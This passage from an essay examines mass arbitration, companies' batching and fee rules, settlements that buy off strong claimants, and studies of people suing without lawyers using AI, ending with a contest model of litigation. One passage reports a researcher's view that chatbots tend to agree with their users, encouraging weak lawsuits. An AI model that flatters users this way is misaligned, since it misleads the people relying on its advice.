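Courts had refused to enforce some clauses that made arbitration too expensive for workers, so companies promised to pay most of the fees themselves. The promise cost them little while hardly anyone filed. Chandrasekher and Horton found that between 2010 and 2016 some lawyers brought dozens or hundreds of related arbitrations against one company, but the filings that followed were far larger. In 2018 Teel Lidow founded FairShake, a website that lets consumers file arbitration claims quickly and cheaply, and tens of thousands of claims followed. The next year the law firm Keller Lenkner began filing for drivers and couriers. Over 12,500 Uber drivers filed claims, and their lawyers demanded the $18.75 million in filing fees that Uber had agreed to pay, according to Glover's *Mass Arbitration* (2022).

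The food delivery company DoorDash had a similar experience. According to JD Supra's *Be Careful What You Wish For, DoorDash*, the AAA charged a courier $300 to start a case and DoorDash $1,900. For 5,010 claims, DoorDash owed $9.5 million before an arbitrator had looked at any of them. It refused to pay and asked for a class-wide lawsuit, which its own contract barred couriers from bringing. The judge ordered DoorDash to pay and told its lawyers that defence firms had "tried for 30 years to keep plaintiffs out of court".

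In 2021 Amazon faced around 75,000 claims from customers who said that its Alexa service had recorded them without their consent. It dropped its arbitration clause and told customers to sue in Washington State instead.

Mass arbitration is the nearest thing to an experiment in what would happen if everyone could make a legal claim cheaply. For a few years it gave workers and customers real bargaining power, though their arguments were no better than before. That power had little to do with the merits, because DoorDash owed $1,900 in fees for each claim, baseless or strong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, calls the tactic extortionate. If a company pays off thousands of weak claims to avoid the fees, the result fails the equal-merits test as badly as a settlement that cheats people with strong claims.

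### The companies rewrite the terms

The leverage depended on a promise to pay fees, in contracts that the companies could change. At first the companies tried to get out of individual cases by refusing to pay, pressing workers to sign new agreements and accusing the claimants' lawyers of bad faith. Then companies and arbitration providers changed the rules.

In 2024 the AAA replaced the fee for each claim with a flat $11,250 to start a mass arbitration, and capped other fees, according to *Mass Arbitration of Individual Claims* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to ban forced arbitration. Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration* estimates that 10,000 claims would have cost a company more than $15 million in administrative fees under the old schedule. For that many claims, the flat fee comes to about $1.13 each. The AAA handles most consumer arbitration, but companies name the provider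 in their contracts, so a provider they found too expensive would risk losing their business. The new rules also require lawyers to affirm that the facts in each claim are true, a safeguard that is easy to defend.

Many companies also added "batching" clauses, under which an arbitrator hears similar claims in groups, and each group waits until the previous one is finished. More than 40% of the arbitration clauses in a 2024 academic study, which Public Citizen cites, had some form of batching. Nearly 80% required steps such as negotiation before a customer could file. Public Citizen calculates that if 1,000 customers' cases are heard in batches of 20, and each batch takes 9.5 months, the last batch finishes after 50 × 9.5 = 475 months, or almost 40 years. This worst case assumes that batches never overlap, but many people would give up even if the wait were five years.

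On August 14, 2026, Amazon brought back arbitration and barred customers from bringing class actions, effective immediately. Customers accept the change by continuing to use Amazon (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits*). When 25 or more people bring cases about the same matter within six months, Amazon's terms group the cases into batches of at least 25. Amazon says arbitration is fast and cheap, and customers may still go to small claims court. Bank of America has also returned to arbitration, after 17 years without it.

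Batching would reduce much of the benefit AI advocates could add. Mondaq reports that generative AI already helps law firms write individual filings in large numbers. The AAA's rules for mass arbitration apply when 25 or more similar claims have the same or coordinated lawyers. Amazon's threshold, as Bensinger describes it, depends on the number of claims, regardless of who brings them. Twenty-five unconnected customers, each with her own AI advocate, could therefore end up in a queue. If they all used the same AI system, a company might argue under the AAA's rules that their representation was coordinated.

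### What the courts have allowed

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has decided several disputes over these new terms, often under California law. *Heckman v. Live Nation*, decided in October 2024, concerned a Ticketmaster contract that sent claims to a new arbitration provider, New Era ADR. New Era's arbitrators could decide a few test cases and apply the results to the rest. The court held the arrangement unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. According to Goodwin, this was partly because people could be bound by a ruling in a case they took no part in, and because Ticketmaster could change its terms without notice, even for past purchases.

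The court's second reason could matter more. CPR's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster’s Online Mass Arbitration Program Is Tossed by the Ninth Circuit* explains that the court found this kind of mass arbitration too unlike ordinary arbitration for the 1925 Act to protect it, so California's old rule against class-action bans applied again. The Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025), which let customers proceed with a lawsuit over ticket fees. Lawyers who defend companies read the decision more narrowly, and Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era’s mass arbitration rules* (2024) argues that it covers only New Era's unusual rules.

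In August 2025 the court also rejected a batching scheme in a case against AviaGames because long delays would discourage customers from making claims, according to a case summary from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). But companies have won too, as when the court let JAMS combine claims because the parties had agreed to its rules (*Ninth Circuit Rejects Plaintiff's Attempt to Contest Consolidation of Arbitration Claims*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025).

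The rulings of 2026 have mostly depended on how a company got people to agree to arbitration. In January the Ninth Circuit held that the staffing company TEKsystems could not enforce an arbitration agreement it had introduced while a class action against it was pending, according to Fenwick's *How to Avoid Arbitration Pitfalls During Class Actions*. In November the court ruled that the online lending platform LendingTree could not move a lawsuit over a breach of data held by the cloud storage company Snowflake to arbitration, because the design of LendingTree's websites meant that users had not really agreed to the terms, Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports. Uber failed the same month to move a class action over its prices into arbitration because of the wording of its own terms, according to Santiago (2026), *Uber’s own fine print sinks its arbitration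 bid in pricing class action*.

The use of staged test cases came before the Ninth Circuit again in *Rios v. HRB Digital*. In a July 2026 brief, retailers and the Chamber of Commerce argued that customers had been free to opt out of arbitration and that test cases make mass arbitration fair to both sides (Retail Litigation Center, *Rios v. HRB Digital*, 2026).

Skilled advocates won the cases against Ticketmaster and AviaGames, and equal AI advocates might win more such cases. But a company that loses over a badly designed website can redesign it, and its lawyers can study each ruling to see which wording to avoid.

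### Buying off the strongest claimant

When an appeals court publishes a decision, lower courts must follow it in later cases. A company that faces many similar claims therefore cares about the rule as well as the money in each case. This is why Galanter expected repeat players to try to shape the rules.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a $10,000 claim against a company. Under current law, the company expects to lose 10% of the cases, at a cost of $1 million. One claimant has unusually clear facts, and if an appeals court decided her case, it would adopt a rule under which the company would lose 50%. The bad precedent would cost the company

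1,000 × (50% − 10%) × $10,000 = $4 million

The claimant can win at most $10,000, so if the company offers her $50,000 to settle, a loyal advocate, whether a lawyer or an AI system, must advise her to accept. A more skilful advocate would work out what the company stands to lose and ask for $500,000. Better advocacy therefore gets her more money, but the court still never decides her case. The other 999 claimants lose an average of $4,000 each and probably never hear about the settlement.

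The company can keep buying off strong claimants until the extra cost exceeds what the precedent would cost it. It would have expected to pay each claimant $1,000 anyway, so the extra cost per claimant is the payment minus $1,000.

| Payment to each strong claimant | Extra cost per claimant | Claimants the company can afford to buy off |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | $10,000 | 400 |
| $50,000 | $49,000 | 81 |
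| $500,000 | $499,000 | 8 |

If the court had only a 50% chance of adopting the rule, these numbers would halve. Cheap AI advocates could make the strategy harder by helping more people with strong claims come forward. With 100 such claimants, the company could still pay each one $11,000, but not $50,000.

An arbitration award sets no precedent for anyone else, so a company in arbitration doesn't need to influence which cases make law. If it gets all its customers to agree to arbitrate, it has largely removed the risk of a court setting a bad precedent on its conduct.

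### Does this really shape the law?

In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, Albiston (1999) studied court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 law that gives many American workers unpaid leave for illness or a new child. She argues that employers settle the cases they are likely to lose and litigate the ones they are likely to win. Albiston calls the result "losing by winning", because a worker with a strong claim gets a settlement, but judges don't write an opinion about her situation, and early opinions can influence later ones.

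Few successful job discrimination claims reach a decision. Of the 1,672 cases in the American Bar Foundation's *Uncertain Justice* (2008), half settled early and another 8% settled late. Workers lost 18% on summary judgment and won 2% at trial. The decided cases therefore include nine defeats on summary judgment for every worker's victory at trial. The defeats also have more influence on the law, because a judge who grants summary judgment usually explains the legal reasons and a jury doesn't.

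This doesn't prove that employers were trying to shape the law. An employer who cared only about the current case would also settle strong claims, because it would expect to lose them. Many of the workers who lost on summary judgment may also have had weak claims. But the law develops from the same skewed set of cases whatever the employers' motives.

How much the skew changes the law is harder to say. Workers who sue under the family-leave law win nearly twice as often as those who sue for discrimination, so selection has at least not made family-leave claims hopeless. Companies also sometimes misjudge which cases to fight. Live Nation could have tried to settle with the customers in *Heckman*, but it kept litigating, and the resulting precedent revived California's rule against class-action bans, at least for contracts like its own.

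The clearest evidence is of companies litigating to win rules that favor them. The $30 at stake in *Concepcion* would not have justified going to the Supreme Court, but AT&T won a rule that protects every company with a similar contract. Evidence that companies routinely overpay in settlements to avoid unfavorable rules is weaker, partly because such settlements are often secret.

### What could weaker parties do about it?

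#### Coordinate

In the example, the other 999 claimants would together gain $3,996,000 from the new rule, almost exactly what the company would lose. If each of them pledged $100, they could offer the strong claimant $99,900 to continue the case, about twice the company's offer. AI advocates could make it much cheaper to find people with the same claim and collect their pledges. But many claimants wouldn't pledge, because they would benefit from the ruling whether or not they paid. One executive could also raise the company's offer in an afternoon, and the claimants would then have to ask all 999 people for more money.

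Organizations such as unions avoid part of this problem because they already collect dues from members and may want the precedent more than the money. A loyal advocate would advise such a client to refuse the $50,000. AI advocates for individuals, however capable, would still advise them to accept it.

*Concerted Arbitration* argues that labor law still protects employees who file arbitration claims together, even though it no longer guarantees them a class action. If so, an employer could not punish employees for filing together or make them promise not to. But labor law covers only employees, and companies such as DoorDash have classified their couriers as independent contractors.

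The Ninth Circuit has also limited what workers can gain by coordinating. Arbitrators had disagreed about whether a travel-nursing company, Aya Healthcare, had valid arbitration agreements, and a trial court relied on some of their decisions to throw out the agreements of hundreds of other workers. The appeals court reversed that ruling on April 1, 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Ninth Circuit shields employer arbitration agreements from mass invalidation tactic*. A few early wins therefore can't free other workers from their agreements. AI advocates could make the same argument hundreds of times at little cost, but each worker would still have to win it.

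Chandrasekher and Horton propose that states create a bounty for winning in arbitration, to attract experienced lawyers for workers and consumers. The bounty would make claims more worthwhile without relying on filing fees, and would reward only successful claims.

#### Rely on public enforcement

The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a worker's arbitration agreement does not stop the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws from suing her employer, because the agency did not sign it. An agency can also act before any dispute starts. Hoffman and Strezhnev found essentially none of the four clauses in about 17,000 leases from the Philadelphia Housing Authority, because federal rules forbid such terms and officials check the leases. Private landlords kept using void clauses, many of which courts would have refused to enforce. The researchers doubt that stricter rules would raise rents,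 since landlords hardly tailor their leases to tenants.

Public enforcement is weak when governments lack the staff or the will to do it. Hoffman and Strezhnev say that the system policing subsidized leases has too few resources, and Public Citizen accuses federal regulators of abandoning their role.

#### Refuse secrecy

The strong claimant could also take the $50,000 and refuse to keep it secret. Other strong claimants would then ask for the same amount, and the company could afford to settle with 81 of them, compared with 400 at $11,000 each. This would make a ruling more likely if there were enough strong cases, though the settlement itself would set no precedent.

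But the company would pay her less if it couldn't keep the settlement secret, and a loyal advocate would have to tell her so. Most people would probably take the larger sum. Legislatures or courts could ban secret settlements for everyone, but the strong claimant would then get less. An AI provider whose system advised many of the claimants might have records of what the company had paid each one. If the provider owed them a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, it could not use what it learned from one to help the next.

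## What has happened since people without lawyers began using AI?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get help drafting a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, at little or no cost. The most complete records of what people did with that help come from the US federal courts, which note for every civil case whether either side lacks a lawyer. Federal courts handle less than a tenth of American civil litigation, and they are hard to use without a lawyer. Filing costs $405, about twice the typical state fee, and the complaint must include enough facts to make the claim plausible.

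### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits over a single product. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total until 2022 and 16.8% in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, which suggests that few people replaced their lawyers with a chatbot, unless other clients took their places.

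Nearly all the growth came from people who were suing, as Shah and Levy's yearly counts show:

| Who had no lawyer | Average, 2015–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff | 19,705 | 39,167 |
| The defendant | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Both | 775 | 1,081 |

People who are daunted by the paperwork can choose not to sue, so making it easier brings more plaintiffs into court. The number of defendants depends mostly on how many people get sued, so the fall in that number doesn't show that AI is useless to them.

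The growth was also concentrated in certain kinds of case. Shah and Levy split 86 categories according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in categories where it was already high, such as civil rights (51%), and barely moved where it was low, such as patents (3%). This pattern would be expected if AI mostly helps people write the complaint, because a patent plaintiff still needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence.

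*The New Pro Se* found a similar result in about 2.8 million filings. Before ChatGPT, the share of plaintiffs suing without a lawyer rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by about 3 points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025.

Most of the newcomers don't seem to be the poorest people. Plaintiffs who cannot afford the filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

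### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused more people to file without lawyers. Everyone got access to the same chatbots at once, so there is no group without AI to compare with. Their evidence is that the share of people filing alone had been stable for two decades, then started rising almost everywhere. In all but six states, more people filed alone in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

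They also ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the economy and politics could explain the rise in filings just as well as AI. Filings were already recovering from the pandemic in 2021, and household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also dropped or weakened 42 enforcement cases in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

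Neither explanation fits very well. People sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The economy could still matter, since hard times might also lead people to sue a lender or a credit bureau. The retreat of federal enforcement may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, before the change of administration.

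The Great Recession, which began in late 2007, gives the critics a better argument. Georgetown Law says self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts cites a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The 2025 count was 79% above the earlier average, a much larger rise than either.

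Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors because they tend to flag people who write English as a second language. But this detector flags only one in 800 older complaints, so it is not raising many false alarms on this kind of document. The 1,600 complaints include some by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes them as the work of people without lawyers. The sample probably over-represents lawyers' complaints, because lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents to the archive it came from. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI is therefore probably higher than 18%.

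Tashea's main objection, that people who use AI to write complaints might have sued without it, is harder to answer. AI probably explains much of the rise, since no other explanation fits both its timing and the kinds of case involved, but nobody can yet say how much.

#### State courts

State courts hear most of the disputes in this debate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes a study of complaints in four state courts. Signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The study left out debt collection, and the increase was greatest among people without lawyers, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

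The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To get a firmer number, they calibrated the detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had almost certainly written some of the text. The calibration makes the trend believable, but any exact percentage, including Shah and Levy's 18%, deserves some caution.

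It is less clear whether AI has brought more cases to state courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and that contract disputes drove the increase. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts suspected generative AI because she saw nothing in the economy to explain the contract cases, but she said courts do not know whether AI is the cause. Contract cases include debt collection, so part of the increase may come from companies suing people rather than from people without lawyers.

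### Are they winning?

Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing, before and after AI:

| How the case ended | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed it | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won a judgment | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The cases also took about as long as before. Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have not really changed. Georgetown Law interprets the same figures more hopefully because people without lawyers lose less often and settle more often. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, which is a small improvement at best.

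The absolute number of settlements within 180 days changed much more, rising from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Even if AI did not improve any one plaintiff's chances, more than twice as many people now reach a settlement, though some settlements may be for token sums.

*The New Pro Se* finds that self-represented complaints resembling AI prose fared worse than others in two large groups of cases, civil rights and "other statutory" (which rest on various federal laws). Its author, Or Cohen-Sasson, scored each complaint on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. He then compared high-scoring complaints with others from the same period, leaving out those written on standard court forms. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others. The high-scoring cases also ended more often before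 the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%).

The flagged complaints did no better on wins. Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the rest. But that is about 3 wins in 47 judgments against 28 in 333, far too few to show a difference. (These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they leave out dismissals and settlements.)

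#### Why the two studies disagree

Both results can be true because the studies make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI became available, whether or not AI wrote the filings. Cohen-Sasson compares AI-style complaints with other recent complaints. About 18% of the finished cases in his comparison were flagged as AI-style. Their dismissal rate was 7.5 points higher, which would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points. In Shah and Levy's data, the dismissal rate rose by 3 points, which they treat as no real change.

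Some of the gap Cohen-Sasson found may also come from timing. Suppose half of cases are dismissed after four months and the other half settle after fourteen. Among cases filed two years ago, half of the finished ones are dismissals. Among cases filed six months ago, all of the finished ones are, because the rest are still pending. AI-style complaints became more common every year, so they tend to be more recent and would look worse in a comparison of finished cases even if they were equally strong. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for the same 180 days. *The New Pro Se* acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending but does not address how much this affects the gap.

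The flag also catches only people who pasted in a chatbot's prose. Someone who asked a chatbot which facts mattered and then wrote the complaint in her own words probably ends up in the comparison group. So the study may show that copying a chatbot's draft works badly but provide little evidence about asking one for advice.

Such drafts might fail for several reasons. Flagged complaints had about 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, but a federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a case looks mainly at whether the facts the plaintiff alleges add up to a claim. Cohen-Sasson also told Law360 that AI removes two filters on weak cases. Writing a complaint used to be hard enough to put off people with weak cases, and lawyers sometimes warned them that they would lose, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), by a writer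 who had worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends companies, describes filings that looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound".

#### What an unchanged average can hide

The people who sue alone today are not the same people who did so in 2019. This is another selection effect, and it means that a flat average could conceal a real benefit from AI. Suppose that 100 people used to sue alone and 20 of them got a settlement. Now 180 people sue and 41 of them settle, which is 23%. These invented numbers match Shah and Levy's percentages, and at least two stories fit them:

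| | The 100 who would have sued anyway | The 80 newcomers | Settlement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps, and newcomers have weaker claims | 26 settle | 15 settle | 23% |
| AI doesn't help, and newcomers have stronger claims | 20 settle | 21 settle | 23% |

In the first explanation, AI is a useful advocate, but the weaker claims partly hide its effect. In the second, AI helps people with good claims get into court but doesn't help them once they are there. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to grade the complaints on their merits or assign AI help by lottery.

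### How far were these plaintiffs from having equal advocates?

Most of the plaintiffs in both studies were far from having an advocate as capable as the other side's, which was usually a lawyer. The finished cases date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the plaintiffs would have used the general-purpose chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's. A chatbot had only the facts of the case that its user thought to provide, and it could not speak for her at a hearing.

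Lawyers could also use AI. Shah and Levy counted entries on the court's docket, which lists everything the parties file and the judge orders. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, the average rose 38%, from 16.9 entries before AI to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. In cases with lawyers on both sides, it rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Some of the extra activity probably comes from lawyers who now draft faster, and activity may keep growing as each side answers the other.

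These studies cannot refute the claim that equal AI advocates would equalize outcomes, because the plaintiffs did not have equal advocates. They are better evidence about access. AI drafting seems to have brought many thousands of people into court, but so far it has not made individual plaintiffs much more likely to win.

Nan Zhong's lawsuits suggest what a determined user can achieve with AI. Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none took the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. By August 2026 he had partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits, Law360 reports. When the universities' lawyers threatened to make him pay their fees, AI helped him respond.

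James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believes AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then threw out her case. He thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Zhong's job had probably taught him to check a machine's work, and few tenants have much practice at that.

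#### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases in which judges have caught this and similar errors. By April 2026 the tally had passed 1,200 cases, about 800 of them in US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). He had recently recorded ten cases from ten courts in a single day.

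*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that a database of rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two a year earlier. The database covers only errors that judges noticed and wrote about, so it doesn't show what share of filings contain invented cases. Part of the rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

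Lawyers also cite cases that AI has made up, and a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs. But a law firm has research databases and junior staff to check each citation, while a person without a lawyer often has only the chatbot that produced the error. At least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had been fined by March 2026, more than half of them since December. The largest award against a self-represented litigant was over $66,000, to a company whose lawyers had spent time looking up cases that did not exist. That plaintiff had also filed the same motions repeatedly, and Charlotin says that many of those fined were abusing the courts in other ways.

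Better AI advocates could remove this kind of weakness. A system that looked up every case before citing it would not make this mistake, even if it were no better at legal argument.

#### A cost for the other side

AI has given self-represented plaintiffs some bargaining power that has little to do with their chances of winning. Kristin White, who defends employers at Fisher Phillips, told Strom that these cases cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs file more motions, demand more documents and ask for larger settlements. Another defence lawyer said opponents had answered her filings within an hour.

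Under the settlement formula, if the two sides meet in the middle of the settlement range, the plaintiff gets half of any extra cost she can impose on the defendant. If a defence would normally cost $60,000, a 15% increase adds $9,000 to that cost and $4,500 to the settlement. As with the fees in mass arbitration, a weak claim gains as much as a strong one. The extra cost could help explain why settlements rose by three points, though a rise that small has many possible causes. White's figure is one defence lawyer's estimate, and her firm has some reason to tell clients that such cases are expensive.

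### Defendants who never answer

So far the evidence concerns people who chose to sue. Most tenants and debtors are in court because someone sued them, and a drafting tool doesn't help those who don't respond to the suit.

Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Tenants respond more often, but in the county's eviction cases in 2023, somewhat more than half failed to file an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Nearly 92% of the landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of the tenants.

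People fail to answer lawsuits for reasons that have little to do with the strength of their case. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a Los Angeles tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed. He may well have had a defence, but he missed the deadline to answer, which was in the fine print. A clerk at the same court says she often sees people struggle to fill in forms, but the law forbids her to give legal advice. A chatbot could have found the deadline if the tenant had thought to give it a photograph of the notice.

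#### Getting people to respond

Stanford researchers are now working on this with the Los Angeles court, the largest trial court in the country. They first analysed about 150,000 eviction filings and interviewed more than 100 people who had used the court. Many tenants did not understand the notices or the deadlines and could not find reliable help.

The team is running a randomized trial of a new notice system that doesn't require AI. It combines redesigned paper notices with text-message reminders and free online access to the court documents. If it works, it would also make AI advocates more useful, because an advocate can only help someone who knows about the case in time. If it fails, tenants may be staying away for other reasons, such as having no rent money or no hope of winning, and a better chatbot would probably not reach them either.

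The researchers have also begun piloting an AI tool that asks people about their situation and refers them to legal help, and an online system for settling disputes, which they are designing with the AAA. As of August 2026, they had funding for up to three years. Trials like these could compare similar people who did and did not get the help, a comparison the federal studies lack. But a referral tool does much less than an advocate, and it can only help people as much as the legal services it refers them to.

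Other projects have made less progress in measuring results. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* asks volunteers to use AI on a fictional legal problem while researchers watch, and has housing lawyers and court staff rate the answers. This tests whether people trust the advice and whether experts think it is good, but not whether the advice helps anyone keep their home.

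A few courts plan to offer AI help themselves. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, is building a tool called the Litigant Portal with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can click through a guide to their kind of case or ask an AI assistant. Both rely on material the court supplied and help users prepare the right forms. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) explains that such a tool has to work for a person who arrives with the wrong form, a phone at 10% battery and a hearing in twenty minutes.

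Court tools also spread slowly. The country's roughly 14,000 local court jurisdictions have no standard technology, which Stanford HAI thinks may deter private companies from building tools for them. People can use a general chatbot in any jurisdiction, but they have to know to ask it for help.

#### Checking the judgment when nobody answers

Another approach is to protect defendants who don't respond. In these cases, California law still requires the company suing over a debt to prove certain things before it can get a default judgment. Los Angeles court staff check up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, with about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements in each.

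Worledge and colleagues audited 188 of these cases, in all of which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts and sues to collect them. In 4%, the court should have refused, for example because the company had sued too late or had not shown that it owned the debt. In 10%, the company had asked for too much. In 32%, the court should have made the company correct its papers first. The team estimates that the court may be entering over a thousand wrong judgments a year in debt cases.

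The Default Assistant is an AI system that reads the case file, checks each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on. In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those who used it were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching long documents.

The students had more time than court staff do, so the tool might help more in a real courthouse, where a reviewer has four minutes. It might also help less if busy staff accept its recommendations without reading the highlighted passages. The tool covers only debt buyers in one court, and a judge still has to act on what it finds.

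If the results hold up, the tool would do more for most debtors than an AI advocate they never open. It also doesn't have to match the company's lawyers, because the court does the checking. But many of the errors it catches would only delay the company, which can correct its papers and file again. The tool also checks only the documents in the file, so a debtor who has already paid, or whom the company has confused with someone of the same name, still has to tell the court.

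## What happens when both sides have the same AI but different stakes?

So far, most people who have sued with a chatbot's help have faced better advocates than their own. Nobody has yet measured outcomes in a court where both sides have equally good AI, so the best guide is economic theory. Economists often treat a lawsuit as a contest in which each side buys arguments and evidence, and the side that buys more is more likely to win. Even when both sides pay the same price for the same quality, one may buy much more because it has more to lose.

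### Litigation as a contest

In 1988 Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, described a judge who weighs each side's arguments together with the merits of the case and an element of luck, and finds for whichever side seems stronger. In the simplest version the merits are even, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a tenant writes x pages and her landlord writes y, her chance is

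x / (x + y)

A page here stands for any unit of legal work, such as an hour of research or a witness statement.

Suppose the tenant has T at stake and pays a for each page, while the landlord has L at stake and pays b. Each side keeps writing until one more page would cost as much as it adds to that side's expected winnings. Calculus gives the two stopping points:

Tenant: T × y / (x + y)² = a

Landlord: L × x / (x + y)² = b

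Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

x / y = (T / a) / (L / b)

The ratio of their chances of winning is also x / y. So if a page costs both sides the same, the ratio of their chances equals the ratio of their stakes.

Suppose a tenant has $10,000 at stake and the landlord has $50,000, because the ruling would affect the landlord's other cases. At first, the landlord's experienced lawyers produce a page for $10, while the same work costs the tenant $100.

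| | Cost per page (tenant, landlord) | Pages written | Money spent | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100, $10 | 2 and 96 | $192 and $961 | 2% |
| Equal AI | $10, $10 | 139 and 694 | $1,389 and $6,944 | 17% |
| Equal AI, ten times cheaper | $1, $1 | 1,389 and 6,944 | $1,389 and $6,944 | 17% |

Equal AI makes the tenant more than eight times as likely to win, but she still loses five times out of six, even though her case is as good as the landlord's. The landlord also spends seven times as much as before. Katz showed that this happens because an extra argument is worth most in a close case, so when the weaker side spends more and makes the case closer, the stronger side has reason to spend more too.

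If AI then becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, the tenant gains nothing, because both sides spend the same amount as before and buy ten times as many pages. Federal dockets did get longer after AI arrived, which is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it.

Better facts help her, though they don't remove the landlord's advantage. Suppose her case would win 80% of the time when both sides work equally hard, or odds of 4 to 1. The difference in stakes lowers those odds to 4 to 5, so she wins 44% of the time. A tenant whose case would win 20% of the time with equal effort would win about 5%. Two tenants with the same defence would have different chances of winning if one landlord had more at stake.

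Katz took this as formal confirmation of Galanter's argument about repeat players. He also saw a possible benefit, because the side with more to gain from a ruling may be arguing for the rule that is better for everyone on average. That reasoning is less convincing in a housing case, where the landlord may have more at stake only because it owns more apartments.

#### The same contest before a settlement

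Katz left settlement out of his model, and including it changes the results considerably. With equal AI, going to trial is worth $278 to the tenant, because she would win $1,667 on average and spend $1,389. A trial would cost the landlord an average of $15,278, counting its legal bill and the one-in-six risk of losing $50,000. If they settled at the midpoint of those two amounts, she would get about $7,800, which is more than the $5,000 her claim is worth on its merits. Before AI, the midpoint was about $970.

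A tenant who would usually lose at trial might still get a good settlement because the landlord fears a precedent. But the landlord has to believe she would go through with a trial worth $278 to her. Losing two days' pay could make the trial not worth it for her, and a landlord who knew that could offer her very little.

#### A price advantage for the person suing

For now, AI sometimes lets individuals litigate for less than companies do. If a chatbot writes a page for $10 and a company's lawyer charges $50 to read it, check its citations and reply, the difference in price offsets the company having five times as much at stake.

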